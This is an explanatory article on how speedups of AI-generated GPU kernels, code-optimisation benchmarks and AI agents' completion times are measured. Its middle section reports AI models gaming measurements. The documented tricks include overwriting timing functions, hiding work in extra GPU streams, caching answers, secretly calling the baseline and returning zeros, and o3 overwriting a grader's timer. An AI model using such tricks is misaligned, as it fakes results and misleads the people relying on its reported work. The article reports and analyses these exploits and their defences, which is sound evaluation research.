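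The correlation between speedup and remaining distance from the limit is near zero because PyTorch starts close to the limit on some problems and very far from it on others. If it started equally far from the limit on every problem, a higher speedup would always mean a shorter remaining distance, and the correlation would be −1.

Speedup still has some use. Lin and colleagues also calculated the share of the possible time saving that each kernel achieved, h = (Tr − Tk)/(Tr − Ts). Speedup had a correlation of 0.81 with h, and their own score had a correlation of 0.98. They present the 0.98 correlation as validation of the score, but it follows almost entirely from the formula. With PyTorch as the baseline, the score equals 1/(2 − h), so it rises with h for any set of kernels.

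### When the limit itself is wrong

A program called SOLAR counts the FLOP and bytes in the PyTorch version of each problem, then applies the roofline formula to calculate the limits. The calculated limits can be too low or too high.

The limit may be too low for any kernel to reach. Data that does not all fit on the chip may have to move between memory and chip more than once, and heat or a power cap may keep the GPU below its peak. SOLAR can account for the size of the on-chip memory, but not for slowdown from heat. In the earlier example, suppose the real minimum were 70 microseconds instead of 50. The 75-microsecond kernel should then score 0.86, but the benchmark would give it 0.67, which overstates how much time could still be saved.

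SOLAR's calculated limit applies to one way of doing the task, so it can be too high, and a kernel that does the task differently can beat it. SOLAR uses only the sizes of the inputs, so it misses savings that depend on their values, such as skipping repeated data. It also starts from the operations in the PyTorch program, and a better algorithm may need fewer. For example, a limit based on the schoolbook method of matrix multiplication would not apply to a kernel that used Strassen's method. Zhang and colleagues report something similar in three KernelBench problems, where the best models simplified the algebra and achieved genuine speedups of more than 10x.

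A kernel that runs faster than the limit scores above 1. In the example, a time of 45 microseconds would score 1.11. Lin and colleagues treat such scores as a reason to check both the limit and the kernel, since the limit may be wrong or the kernel can appear to beat it by cheating.

### Averaging speedups

Suppose a new program is ten times faster than the old one on one test and ten times slower on another. Its speedups are 10x and 0.1x, and the three common averages disagree:

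- The arithmetic mean is (10 + 0.1)/2 = 5.05.
- The geometric mean is √(10 × 0.1) = 1.
- The harmonic mean is 2/(1/10 + 1/0.1), or about 0.2.

If each test took the old program 100 seconds, the new one takes 10 seconds on the first and 1,000 on the second. The total rises from 200 seconds to 1,010, so the overall speedup is about 0.2x, the same as the harmonic mean. The arithmetic mean would be right if both tests took the new program equally long, but there is seldom reason to expect that. If the new program is the baseline instead, the old one has speedups of 0.1x and 10x, so the arithmetic mean leads to the contradiction that each program is 5.05 times as fast as the other.

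The geometric mean avoids this contradiction because swapping the programs gives the reciprocal of the result. But it does not correspond to any total running time, and one very large speedup can hide a serious slowdown. *GSO* (Shetty, Jain and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of speedups of 0.1x and 1,000x, which have a geometric mean of 10 but a harmonic mean of 0.2.

With three invented programs, each kind of average can produce a different winner:

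| Program | Speedups | Arithmetic | Geometric | Harmonic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10x, 0.1x | **5.05** | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| B | 4x, 0.5x | 2.25 | **1.41** | 0.89 |
| C | 1.2x, 1.2x | 1.20 | 1.20 | **1.20** |

An experimenter who knows how often users run each task doesn't need these averages. The overall speedup is the baseline's total time divided by the new program's, with each task's time weighted by its frequency.

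The average speedup also depends on which tasks are included. Zhang and colleagues removed three KernelBench chains whose correct output is always zero. GPT-5.5's kernels for these chains simply returned zeros, with speedups of 71x, 34x and 235x. Including them would raise the model's average speedup on chains from 0.85x to about 0.98x.

A stricter correctness test can also raise the average speedup. When Zhang and colleagues reduced the permitted numerical error from 0.001 to 0.0001, GPT-5.5's average speedup on single operations rose from 0.90x to 1.25x, although no kernel had become faster. The average included only the problems that GPT-5.5 solved correctly, and the stricter test reduced their share from 99% to 83%. The kernels that now failed were for problems that involve adding up many numbers, where small rounding errors accumulate. Most of them were slower than PyTorch, so excluding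 them raised the average.

### Benchmarks with human-written targets

GSO, SWE-Perf and SWE-fficiency test whether AI agents can speed up real open-source software. Each task starts from an improvement that a human programmer once made. The agent receives the code from before that improvement and produces a patch, a set of changes to the code. The human programmer's own change is the reference patch. To make sure that each task offers a real gain, each benchmark has a rule that the reference patch must pass:

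| Benchmark | Tasks | What runs against the clock | Rule for the reference patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSO | 102 | Performance tests written by AI | At least 1.2x on each selected test, or 1.1x for some tasks with few tests |
| SWE-Perf | 140 | The project's existing unit tests | A statistically supported gain above 5% |
| SWE-fficiency | 498 | Scripts that run a chosen workload | Mean time falls by more than twice the standard deviation of the new times |

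An agent succeeds at a GSO task if its patch is correct and reaches at least 95% of the human programmer's speed, measured by the harmonic mean across the tests. When Shetty and colleagues introduced GSO in 2025, the best model, Anthropic's Claude 4.0, succeeded on fewer than 5% of the tasks, although about 70% of its patches were correct. On 30 April 2026, the leading agent, which used Claude Opus 4.6, scored 41%.

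Shetty and colleagues compared patches with the human's work partly because raw speedups vary between machines. They found that GSO scores were largely stable across machines with enough resources.

### Running the reference patches on other machines

Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?*, tested whether the reference patches still passed the benchmark's own rule. They replayed each of the 740 patches three times on each of four types of Google Cloud machine, for a total of 12 replays per patch. Two types had Intel processors and two had AMD processors, from generations that Google released between 2019 and 2025. Each machine had 64 virtual processors and 256 GB of memory. A task stayed valid only if its reference patch passed in all 12 replays.

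| Result | GSO | SWE-Perf | SWE-fficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 102 | 140 | 498 |
| Ran successfully in every replay | 98 | 138 | 498 |
| Faster than the original code in every replay | 91 | 48 | 470 |
| Passed the benchmark's rule in every replay | 39 | 11 | 411 |
| Median change in running time | −54.20% | −0.03% | −56.04% |
| Median standard deviation across replays (percentage points) | 3.81 | 1.41 | 2.41 |

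SWE-Perf did worst even though its timings varied least. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the small size of the speedups. The median gain was only 0.03%, so even a small variation in timing could make a speedup look like a slowdown. In 101 of the 138 tasks that ran, the median change was within five percentage points of zero. The gains were probably small because of the choice of workload. Programmers usually write unit tests to check that code is correct, so these tests may spend little time in the part that the patch speeds up.

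The 0.03% figure somewhat understates the gain on SWE-Perf. The table gives the ordinary change in running time for the other two benchmarks, but for SWE-Perf it gives the gain that remains after a statistical test, so a real but uncertain gain can appear as almost nothing. Still, only 48 of the 140 patches ran faster than the original code in every replay, and that count does not depend on the test.

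GSO's 39 valid tasks need a different explanation, because 91 of its patches were always faster than the original code, usually by a wide margin. The rule applies to each selected test separately, so a single test that drops from 1.21x to 1.19x in one replay can invalidate a task. The rule also requires a patch to pass all 12 replays, which a patch with an independent 95% chance of passing each would do only 54% of the time. Most of the 63 tasks that failed still contain a real improvement, but their exact thresholds are unreliable.

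Larger speedups can carry over between machines quite well. *HPCAgent-Bench* (2026) compares agents with automatically parallelizing compilers on 722 kernels, and the agents achieved speedups of up to 5x over these compilers. Kernels ranked by speedup fell in a similar order on a second machine, with a rank correlation of at least 0.84. Some individual reversals are still possible at that level, but the agreement is much better than the near-random results for many SWE-Perf patches.

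### How the scoring rule changes the leaderboard

SWE-fficiency does not count successes as GSO does. For each task, it divides the agent's speedup by the human programmer's, so a ratio of 1 means that the agent matched the human. It then takes the harmonic mean of these ratios across all 498 tasks, counting any ratio below 0.001 as 0.001:

score = 498 / (sum of 1/ratio)

A task on which the agent matches the human adds 1 to the sum. Beating the human always lowers this amount by less than 1, but the minimum ratio of 0.001 raises it to 1,000. An agent that matched the human on 497 tasks and had the minimum ratio on one would score 498/(497 + 1,000), or 0.33. An agent that reached half the human's speedup on every task would rank higher, with a score of 0.5.

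Such low ratios can occur when an agent fails a task on which the human's speedup was very large. The benchmark treats a failed patch as no change, which is a speedup of 1x. If the human made the program 500 times faster, the ratio is 0.002, and its reciprocal adds 500 to the sum.

Chen and colleagues found that a few tasks dominate the real scores. For each of the eight agents on both the GSO and SWE-fficiency leaderboards on 30 April 2026, the agent's ten worst tasks made up between 58.5% and 82.8% of the sum. One task, with a ratio of 0.00134, accounted for a third of the sum for Claude Opus 4.5. Without that task, the agent's score would rise from 0.225 to about 0.34.

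All eight agents used the same software, OpenHands, and differed only in the language model:

| Model | GSO score | GSO rank | SWE-fficiency score | SWE-fficiency rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 41.18% | 1 | 0.1553 | 3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 27.45% | 2 | 0.1482 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 26.47% | 3 | 0.2250 | 1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.63% | 4 | 0.1024 | 7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.71% | 5 | 0.1162 | 5 |
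| Gemini 3 Flash | 9.80% | 6 | 0.1056 | 6 |
| GPT-5 | 6.86% | 7 | 0.1571 | 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.92% | 8 | 0.0313 | 8 |

The GSO and SWE-fficiency leaderboards rank nine of the 28 pairs formed by eight agents in opposite order. When Chen and colleagues applied GSO's scoring rule to the SWE-fficiency results, leaving the patches and timings unchanged, the number of such pairs fell to six. When they applied SWE-fficiency's rule to both benchmarks, it rose to 11. The scoring rule therefore explains part of the difference, and the rest comes from the tasks.

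They also kept the harmonic mean but raised the minimum ratio from 0.001 to 0.5, so that one failure could add at most 2 to the sum of reciprocals. Six of the eight SWE-fficiency ranks changed. Claude Opus 4.6 moved from third to first, and Claude Opus 4.5 dropped from first to third. The right choice depends on how the score will be used. A heavy penalty for the worst results makes sense for someone who can't tolerate a single very slow program, while the median ratio or the number of successes better describes an agent's typical work.

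The human targets are also becoming easier to reach. Chen and colleagues took the best patch from ten agents on each of the 450 GSO and SWE-fficiency tasks that remained valid. The best patch matched or beat the human programmer's on 384 tasks and beat the original code on all but one. No single agent did this well, and picking the best of ten timings favours lucky ones. But a benchmark that caps scores at the human's speed will become less and less useful for comparing strong agents. *Accelerate Bench* (2026) avoids a human target by defining each of its 32 tasks as an application and a workload that has to run faster.

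### Different winners on different workloads

PERFOPT-Bench has 12 tasks, each a working C program with deliberate inefficiencies. Cui and colleagues tested seven combinations of a language model and an agent framework, the software that lets the model edit and run code. No combination had the highest speedup on more than four tasks. Results for four of the combinations on five tasks show how much they varied:

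| Task | OpenCode + GPT-5.5 | Codex + GPT-5.5 | OpenCode + Opus 4.7 | Claude Code + Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build settings | 1.2x | 1.1x | 1.3x | 1.2x |
| Image processing | 12.4x | 10.4x | 4.3x | 10.7x |
| Data engine | 11.1x | 3.0x | 16.0x | 23.2x |
| Text processing | 11.9x | 10.3x | 23.5x | 1.0x |
| Graph traversal | 15.9x | 13.5x | 12.5x | 13.6x |

Opus 4.7 was by far the best of the four on text processing with one framework and achieved almost nothing with the other. A single average would hide this, and it can also mislead when it leaves out tasks without valid results. OpenCode with GLM-5.1 had the highest geometric mean, 9.9x, without winning any task, but it had valid results on only ten of the 12 tasks. No combination managed more than 2.3x on either of the two it lacked. On the same ten tasks, Codex with GPT-5.5 averaged 11.4x, compared with 8.2x on all 12.

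Each figure comes from a single run, so some of the differences may be luck. In a separate experiment, Cui and colleagues ran Claude Code with Opus 4.7 on the data-engine task twice more. The first sessions of those runs reached 1.65x and 2.39x, compared with 23.2x in the main test.

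## When the system being timed games the measurement

A poor baseline or a lucky run can inflate a speedup by accident. A program can also inflate it by interfering with the measurement, and AI systems that write fast code often produce such programs. This is a form of reward hacking, which means raising a measured score without doing the intended task. It can happen without anyone planning it, because an optimiser that keeps whichever program has the lowest measured time will keep one that distorts the timing as readily as one that needs less computation.

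### Why a timer is easy to fool

A typical kernel benchmark uses a test script, called a harness, that loads the generated code, compares its output with a reference program's on a few inputs, and then times it over many runs. The generated code usually runs in the same process as the harness, so it can access the same memory. Most of these harnesses are written in Python, where code can replace almost any function in its own process, including the one that reports the elapsed time.

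Checking correctness and speed at different times also lets code game the measurement. It can do the work during the correctness check, save the answer and skip the work once the timing starts.

The correctness check may also be weak. Li, Wang and colleagues note in *CUDA-L1* (2025) that earlier work checked each kernel on only five random inputs. If a kernel is wrong on 1% of random inputs, five inputs have only a 4.9% chance (1 − 0.99⁵) of exposing it. With 1,000 inputs, the number Li and colleagues used, the chance of missing it is about 1 in 23,000. But more inputs of the same kind don't help if the fault lies outside their range. GPT-5.5's fake ReLU kernel was wrong only for negative numbers, and KernelBench's standard inputs contain none.

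### The main exploits and how common they were

Lin and colleagues recorded the exploits they caught when AI agents worked on the problems in SOL-ExecBench. Their checks rejected 589 submissions, or 14.5% of the total:

| Exploit | Submissions | Share of all submissions |
|---|---|---|
| Lower numerical precision | 259 | 6.4% |
| Altered timing functions | 134 | 3.3% |
| Work hidden from the timer in another GPU queue | 100 | 2.5% |
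| Cached answers | 67 | 1.6% |
| Other | 29 | 0.7% |

The tally leaves out any exploits that the checks missed.

The most direct way for a submission to game the measurement is to replace the function that reports elapsed time with one that returns a smaller number.

Generated code can hide work from the timer by using GPU streams, which are queues of work that a GPU can process at the same time. The harness puts start and end markers in the main stream and measures the time between them. If the generated code sends its work to a second stream, almost nothing runs between the markers, so the measured time is close to zero. The same error occurs when an experimenter stops the timer as soon as a kernel is queued, but here the generated code causes it.

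Lin and colleagues describe a subtler version that uses a CUDA Graph, a recording of GPU work that a program can replay. The first pass wrote the right answer to the output, but the recording didn't include the kernel, so every timed replay did nothing. A programmer could do this by accident, by forgetting to specify which stream the kernel should use.

Caching relies on the harness repeating the same test. The code saves its answer during the correctness check and returns the saved copy in the timed runs. In a related trick, the code returns a placeholder that does the calculation only when the harness compares it with the reference answer, after the timer has stopped. Li and colleagues learned of this trick from users on GitHub. They also found generated code that shrank the problem, for example by reducing the number of inputs in a batch.

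### Training a model with a faulty timer

Exploits become more common when developers also use a benchmark's timings to train the model. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, receives a score for each attempt and becomes more likely to repeat whatever scored well. Li and colleagues used this method to train a language model to write kernels in CUDA, Nvidia's system for programming its GPUs, with the measured speedup as the score.

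In the first version, 82 of the 250 generated kernels ran work in extra streams that the timer didn't measure, and the overall speedup appeared to be 18x. If that figure is a mean and the other 168 kernels averaged 3x, the 82 must have averaged about 49x.

Li and colleagues changed the harness so that the end marker waits for every stream to finish. The final model's kernels then had a mean speedup of 3.12x and a median of 1.42x. These figures don't give a clean before-and-after comparison, because they don't come from timing the original 250 again. A few very large speedups, up to 120x, raise the mean well above the median. The baseline was KernelBench's default, so the TF32 problem that Zhang and colleagues later corrected may have inflated some results.

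Careful timing would not have exposed the hidden work. During training, Li and colleagues timed each kernel for 30 minutes on a GPU reserved for it, running the kernel and the baseline in random order. They repeated any measurement of a speedup above 3x on a second GPU. These precautions reduce noise, but work that a kernel runs in another stream goes untimed on every run and every GPU.

They therefore added two defences against cheating. When a score jumps suddenly, a second model inspects the code and compares it with the three most similar cases in a database of known exploits. The training program also caps each score at 1.5 standard deviations from the mean, so that no single result dominates. The cap reduces the reward for cheating, but also the reward for a real breakthrough.

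### Passing off the baseline as a new kernel

Some exploits don't tamper with the timer. If a model is asked to write a new kernel and its code calls PyTorch's existing one instead, the answer is correct and the measured time is accurate. The speedup of about 1x is unlikely to raise suspicion, even though the model hasn't written a new kernel.

Baronio, Marsella and colleagues (2025), in *Kevin*, explain why reinforcement learning can encourage this. They gave an incorrect kernel a score of zero and a correct one 0.3 plus its speedup, so a copy of the baseline scored about 1.3. Training then converted each score r into an advantage, which determines how strongly the model learns from that attempt:

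advantage = (r − mean) / standard deviation

The mean and standard deviation cover all attempts at the same task, 16 in the simplest setup. If 15 attempts fail and one copies the baseline, the copy's advantage is √15, or about 3.9, whether it scores 0.1 or 1.3. Training therefore strongly pushes a model that rarely writes a correct kernel towards copying.

In early experiments, a small model with 7 billion parameters often copied the baseline. Baronio and colleagues switched to QwQ-32B, a stronger model that more often produced legitimate solutions it could learn from. It still cheated in part, by writing kernels for easy steps such as ReLU and leaving the computationally heavy convolution to PyTorch. The team then gave a score of zero to any answer that used PyTorch's own operators and banned the error-handling statements that had let a broken kernel fall back on the baseline.

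They also made three changes to KernelBench's harness. They ran each kernel in a sandbox, so that a crash would not stop the training. They enlarged the inputs of tasks so small that launching the kernel took up much of the running time. Finally, they changed the order of the tests. The harness had run the reference program just before the new kernel, which could then receive the same memory for its output, with the right answer still in it. A kernel that calculated only part of the output could therefore pass. They fixed this by running the new kernel first.

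The same kind of cheating appeared with a much stronger model. Tehrani, Emara and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation*, trained OpenAI's GPT-5 to write kernels in Triton, a language based on Python. A correct kernel's reward was

σ(1 + speedup − 1.8), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

A program that matches the baseline's speed earns 0.55. Before training, GPT-5's correct kernels had a geometric mean speedup of 0.73x, which earns 0.48. So a program that called an existing routine and ran as fast as the baseline would have earned more than a typical correct attempt.

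Tehrani and colleagues list six kinds of cheating:

- calling the existing routine directly
- calling it and then passing the result through a new kernel that only copies it
- adding new kernels that change nothing, for instance by adding zero
- running a new kernel and ignoring its output
- setting a condition so that the program always takes the old route
- writing a new kernel but never calling it

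Their first check traces the code from its starting point and requires it to refer to at least one new kernel. As they describe it, this would catch only the first and last kinds of cheating, because the other four mention a new kernel somewhere. A second check, in which GPT-5 reviews the code, has to catch the rest. The paper does not report how often the model cheated or how often the reviewer was wrong, so it is hard to tell how well the checks worked.

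### AI agents on timed tasks

Similar behaviour appears when models are tested, rather than trained, on a timed task. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tested OpenAI's o3 and reported the results in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). The model cheated in 0.7% of runs on HCAST, a large set of mostly software tasks. On RE-Bench, a smaller set of AI research tasks, it cheated in 39 of 128 runs, or 30.4%.

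Two of the RE-Bench tasks were to make code run faster. One was to produce a faster kernel, and METR found that o3 cheated in 6 of 24 runs by overwriting the grader's timer or copying the grader's answer. The other was to shorten the running time of a script for fine-tuning, or further training, a language model. *Reproducing METR's RE-Bench Reward Hacking Results*, a replication project, calls it "the most hackable task". On this task, o3 cheated in all 21 runs, for example by computing the result in advance and caching it.

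The remaining 12 cases came from a programming task that was not scored on speed, so timing cannot explain all of them. METR suggests that o3 cheated more on RE-Bench because it could see the entire scoring function, but notes that the tasks may also have been harder and that the software running the model was different.

Later models have cheated too. *Hungry Hungry Reward Hackers and How We Catch Them* reports a growing number of cases on GSO, the benchmark of real optimisation tasks, and presents a tool for detecting them. It argues that difficult, realistic tasks are enough to make models start cheating, even when the tasks aren't impossible. GPT-5.5's fake kernels from May 2026 are consistent with this.

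### What the defences cost

Running each submission in a separate process stops it from interfering with later tests and lets the harness discard a run that crashes or hangs. A separate process does not protect a timer that runs inside it alongside the submission. Lin and colleagues therefore also check, before and after each run, that the timing functions are still at their original memory addresses. Moving the timer to another process would be safer, but communication between processes takes time, which matters for a kernel that finishes in tens of microseconds.

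SOL-ExecBench makes caching harder by placing the inputs at new addresses for each timed run. Code can then no longer recognise an input by its address, but the numbers in the input stay the same, so code that recognises them could still return a cached answer. Using new numbers in every run would prevent this, but checking the answers would then require running the reference program each time.

Hidden tests catch code that works only on the visible inputs, such as GPT-5.5's fake ReLU kernel. However, *EvilGenie* (2025), a study of cheating on general programming tasks, found that hidden tests added very little. KernelBench may have benefited more because its standard inputs covered a narrow range. A badly chosen hidden test can also reject code that is legitimately specialised.

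A language model that reviews submissions can catch tricks that no test anticipates. *EvilGenie* found this highly effective when the cheating was unambiguous. It is less useful when the model cannot read the code, as with some SOL-ExecBench submissions that disguised machine instructions as ordinary text. Lin and colleagues also have people inspect any kernel that might become a new baseline, but human inspection is too slow to use on every submission.

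Simple bans are easy to enforce, but they exclude some legitimate programs. Error handling is normal in good software, and the fastest solution may combine PyTorch's convolution with a new kernel for the other steps. Kevin's rules reject both. SOL-ExecBench bans extra streams, which legitimate programs use to run several tasks at once, so a submission may be unable to reproduce a baseline that PyTorch's compiler produced. Lin and colleagues accept this because large language-model kernels usually gain little from extra streams. Li and colleagues allow extra streams and wait for all of them to finish, but this works only if the harness can identify every stream.

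### Timing the whole system

Another defence is to put the new kernel into real software and time the whole system. *RealisticTritonBench* (Huang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) does this with 31 tasks from accepted changes to open-source AI software, including PyTorch and two programs that run language models. A generated kernel succeeds if it matches the human programmer's version on the project's unit tests, preserves the accuracy of the AI model that uses it, and reaches at least 98% of the human version's speed on both the latency of the first token and the latency of each later one.

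On average across five language models, 43.23% of attempts passed every unit test, but only 18.71% succeeded overall. Of the kernels that passed every unit test, only 47.65% preserved the AI model's accuracy. Unit tests alone would therefore have accepted many kernels that made the AI model less accurate. Huang and colleagues examined the failures and found mostly ordinary programming mistakes, such as calls to functions that do not exist, so these results do not show that the language models cheated.

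They argue that whole-system results are hard to inflate without a real improvement. This is plausible for cached answers, which help little when requests keep changing, and the accuracy test should catch many kernels that skip part of the work. But if generated code can access the timer, it can alter the result of a whole-system test too.

Whole-system timing also takes a lot of work and is less sensitive to changes in a single kernel. Huang and colleagues manually examined about 2,000 proposed code changes to find their 31 tasks, then built a working copy of the software for each one. By Amdahl's law, if a kernel accounts for 5% of the latency, making it twice as fast speeds up the whole system by only 2.6%. The same kernel could take 40% longer and still meet the 98% requirement. A stricter requirement would reject more good kernels by chance, since the measured speedups varied by about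 1% between runs.

### Whether lower precision is cheating

Some shortcuts are clearly legitimate. One KernelBench task multiplies an N × N diagonal matrix, which is zero everywhere off its diagonal, by an N × M matrix. PyTorch's version does the full multiplication, which takes about N²M operations. The CUDA-L1 model's version multiplies each row of the second matrix by the matching diagonal entry, which takes only NM operations, and it ran 64 times as fast. This shortcut is mathematically valid for every input, and users get the full benefit.

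Lower precision is harder to classify. A submission may convert 32-bit numbers to 16 bits, do the calculation faster and convert the answer back. This was the most common exploit in SOL-ExecBench, and excluding it would lower the share of rejected submissions from 14.5% to 8.1%.

The argument for allowing 16-bit arithmetic is that many AI models already use it and do not need more digits. But the baseline did a more demanding calculation, and the test may not reveal the lost accuracy. For example, the standard 16-bit format cannot represent 2,049. A program that uses it to add up 4,096 ones, one at a time, gets stuck at 2,048, but a test with only 1,000 ones would show no error.

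Lin and colleagues allow lower precision when the inputs and outputs keep their original format and the answer stays within a tight tolerance. For most problems, they set the tolerance by running the reference program repeatedly on random inputs and adding a 25% safety margin. Testing the answer rather than the method seems sensible, but it requires a good tolerance. One that is too loose lets inaccurate kernels through, while one that is too tight rejects kernels whose rounding errors differ only because they add the numbers in a different order.

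The baseline should be allowed the same optimizations as the new code. Zhang and colleagues applied this principle when they corrected KernelBench by letting the baseline use the faster TF32 format instead of banning it for the new kernels.

Even a well-chosen tolerance limits only the error in one kernel's output. For a kernel inside a language model, users care more about whether the model's answers get worse, which RealisticTritonBench tests directly. That test would allow lower precision wherever it doesn't make the answers worse, but the results would apply only to the models and tasks tested.

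## How the speed of an AI agent is measured

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in steps, using tools such as a web browser or a command line. An agent can be slow even if its model produces text quickly, because it may write more than necessary, repeat failed steps or wait a long time for its tools. Measuring an agent's speed therefore means timing whole tasks as well as the model's output.

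### Tokens and response time

A language model first processes its prompt, which is all the text and images it receives. It then generates its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Time to first token is the delay between sending the request and receiving the first token, including any time in a queue. Time per output token is the average gap between tokens after that. An answer of n tokens takes

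response time = time to first token + (n − 1) × time per output token

If the first token arrives after 1.5 seconds and the rest follow every 20 milliseconds, a 500-token answer takes about 11.5 seconds and a 20-token answer takes about 1.9 seconds.

"Tokens per second" can mean several things. In this example, the model generates 50 tokens a second once it has started, but if the wait before it starts is included, it averages 44 over the long answer and 11 over the short one. The difference matters for agents because their outputs are often short, just enough to request a click or run a command. Operators also quote tokens per second for all their users together, which can be thousands of times what any one user gets.

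### Why speed depends on the service

Language-model services gain a lot of throughput from batching, at some cost in latency, because a chip has to read the model's parameters from memory to generate a token and one reading can serve many users. Suppose a service generates one token for every user in each round, and a round takes 10 milliseconds plus 0.1 for each user:

| Users in the batch | Time per output token | Tokens per second for each user | Tokens per second in total |
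|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.1 ms | 99 | 99 |
| 100 | 20 ms | 50 | 5,000 |
| 400 | 50 ms | 20 | 8,000 |

With the same model and hardware, an agent that needs 5,000 tokens would take about 50 seconds to generate them if it had the service to itself, but 250 seconds in the batch of 400. The provider chooses the batch size, so a model's speed depends partly on the service that runs it.

MLPerf Inference, a benchmark run by the industry consortium MLCommons, measures only throughput in its Offline scenario, where all requests are ready at the start. In its Server scenario, requests arrive over time and answers must meet latency limits. For DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model, Nvidia lists these limits as 2 seconds to the first token and 80 milliseconds per output token. The system must also keep 99% of the model's 16-bit accuracy, which limits how much numerical precision a company can give up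 for speed.

Version 6.0, from April 2026, added an Interactive scenario with stricter latency limits for DeepSeek-R1. Nvidia reported these results for its own hardware, in tokens per second:

| Model | Offline | Server | Interactive |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2,494,310 | 1,555,110 | 250,634 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 1,046,150 | 1,096,770 | 677,199 |

Throughput on DeepSeek-R1 was ten times as high without latency limits as under the strictest ones. Some of that gap may be due to hardware, because the figures come from several entries that may have used systems of different sizes. GPT-OSS-120B even had slightly higher throughput in the Server scenario than in the Offline scenario, although removing a latency limit should not reduce throughput on the same system.

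Comparing companies' results is even harder. According to The Decoder's *Nvidia sets new MLPerf records with 288 GPUs*, Nvidia, AMD and Intel submitted different configurations, models and scenarios, and each emphasised the figures that suited it. Chipmakers also help to write the tests; MLCommons' *Congratulations to MLPerf Inference v6.0* thanks Nvidia and AMD employees for their work on new benchmarks.

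Software can change these results without new chips. In *MLPerf Benchmarks*, Nvidia credits software with gains of up to 1.6x between versions 6.0 and 6.1; it retrieved the version 6.1 results in September 2026. Nvidia also reports that throughput grew almost in proportion to the number of GPU racks when it went from one rack to four, with a scaling efficiency of 99%.

A system can have very high throughput and still answer every user slowly. Nvidia lists 2,028,030 tokens per second for a 288-GPU system running DeepSeek-R1 under the Server limits. Those limits require only 12.5 tokens per second for each user, so the system could reach that total by serving about 162,000 users at the slowest permitted rate. At that rate, the 5,000-token agent would take 400 seconds.

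### From response time to completion time

An agent's completion time is the wall-clock time from receiving the instruction to finishing the task. If the agent does one thing at a time, this is

completion time = sum over all steps of (response time + tool time + waiting time)

The sum includes failed steps and their retries. Tool time is the time other software takes to do what the agent asked, such as running a test or loading a page. Waiting time covers deliberate pauses and any delay while a person approves an action.

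Suppose one agent generates 100 tokens a second and needs 20,000 tokens for a task, while another generates 50 a second and needs 5,000. Generation takes the first agent 200 seconds and the second 100, so the agent with the slower model finishes sooner. If each tool call adds 2 seconds, and the first agent makes 40 calls and the second makes 10, their totals are 280 and 120 seconds.

An agent that fails may have to start again. If every attempt takes time T and succeeds independently with probability p, the expected time to a success is T/p. At a success rate of 40%, the second agent would need 300 seconds on average, so the first would be quicker if it always succeeded. This assumes that someone notices each failure immediately and that each new attempt is as likely to succeed as the first attempt.

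### Timing deployed agents

In *cua-speedrun*, Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues (2026) timed agents that operate a computer by looking at screenshots and controlling the mouse and keyboard. They tested 56 configurations, each a combination of a model, its settings and the software around it, on 50 tasks from OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary desktop work. They chose the 50 tasks from a set of 295 so that the agents would rank nearly the same as on the full set. Every configuration used the same type of virtual machine. The clock ran from when the agent received its instruction until it finished or reached a limit, which excluded the time spent preparing the machine and checking the result.

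OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra took 89.5 seconds per task on average at its low reasoning setting, which limits how much the model works through a problem before it acts. The model and the agent's own software took 75.7 seconds of this, carrying out actions and returning screenshots took 12.7, and pauses that the agent requested took 1.1. The agent generated 1,579 tokens per task, or about 21 for each of the 75.7 seconds. Those seconds include the time to first token at every step, so this is not the model's generation rate.

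The standard system paused for two seconds after every action before taking a screenshot. Aggarwal and colleagues built a version that returned the screenshot within 28 milliseconds. This cut the environment's share of the time from 12.7 seconds to 0.3, but the average task took longer, 99.0 seconds instead of 89.5. The screenshots now often arrived before the application had responded. In one case, the agent opened a "Save As" window, received a screenshot without it and requested another screenshot 5.8 seconds later. The number of steps per task rose from 5.9 to 8.2, and requested pauses rose from 1.1 to 4.7 seconds. Even without this side effect, Amdahl's law would have limited the saving to 14%, because the environment accounted for only 12.7 of the original 89.5 seconds.

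Aggarwal and colleagues conclude that fast agents generate fewer tokens rather than generating them faster. To support this, they recalculated the times as if every model produced 100 tokens a second. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, at its low setting, had finished slightly sooner than Astra, in 85.9 seconds, but it used 1,795 tokens and falls behind at the common rate. However, the recalculation gives Astra a time of only about 30 seconds, a third of what it really took, because it leaves out everything the agent does apart from generating tokens. Three configurations with almost the same token count show how much this omits:

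| Model, low setting | Tokens | Steps | Time | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 1,579 | 5.9 | 89.5 s | 90.8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1,564 | 16.6 | 127.1 s | 91.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 1,598 | 39.5 | 492.2 s | 33.6% |

A step here is one request to the computer, which may contain several actions. The table compares different models and services, so it does not isolate the effect of step count on completion time, but it does show that token count alone does not predict completion time.

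An agent can sometimes finish sooner by generating more tokens. When Aggarwal and colleagues raised Gemini 3 Flash Preview from its low to its medium setting, it generated 4,125 tokens per task instead of 1,598 but finished in 268 seconds instead of 492. At the low setting, it kept repeating actions that did not work, such as trying to enter spreadsheet text through key combinations. Gemini 3.8 Flash, by contrast, took twice as long at medium as at low and scored 91.6% at both settings.

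Putting several actions into one response also saved time. When Aggarwal and colleagues limited Astra, at its highest setting, to one action per response, its average time rose from 127 to 183 seconds, while its score stayed the same.

Retrying hardly helped Astra. It ran the 50 tasks five times at its low setting, completing 42 of them every time and two of them four times. It never fully completed the other six. The formula T/p would be misleading here because Astra's failures were concentrated on the same few tasks.

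Aggarwal and colleagues acknowledge that all these times depend on the providers' services at the time of the tests. Someone who repeats the tests next year could get different times from the same models.

### Growing prompts and repeated mistakes

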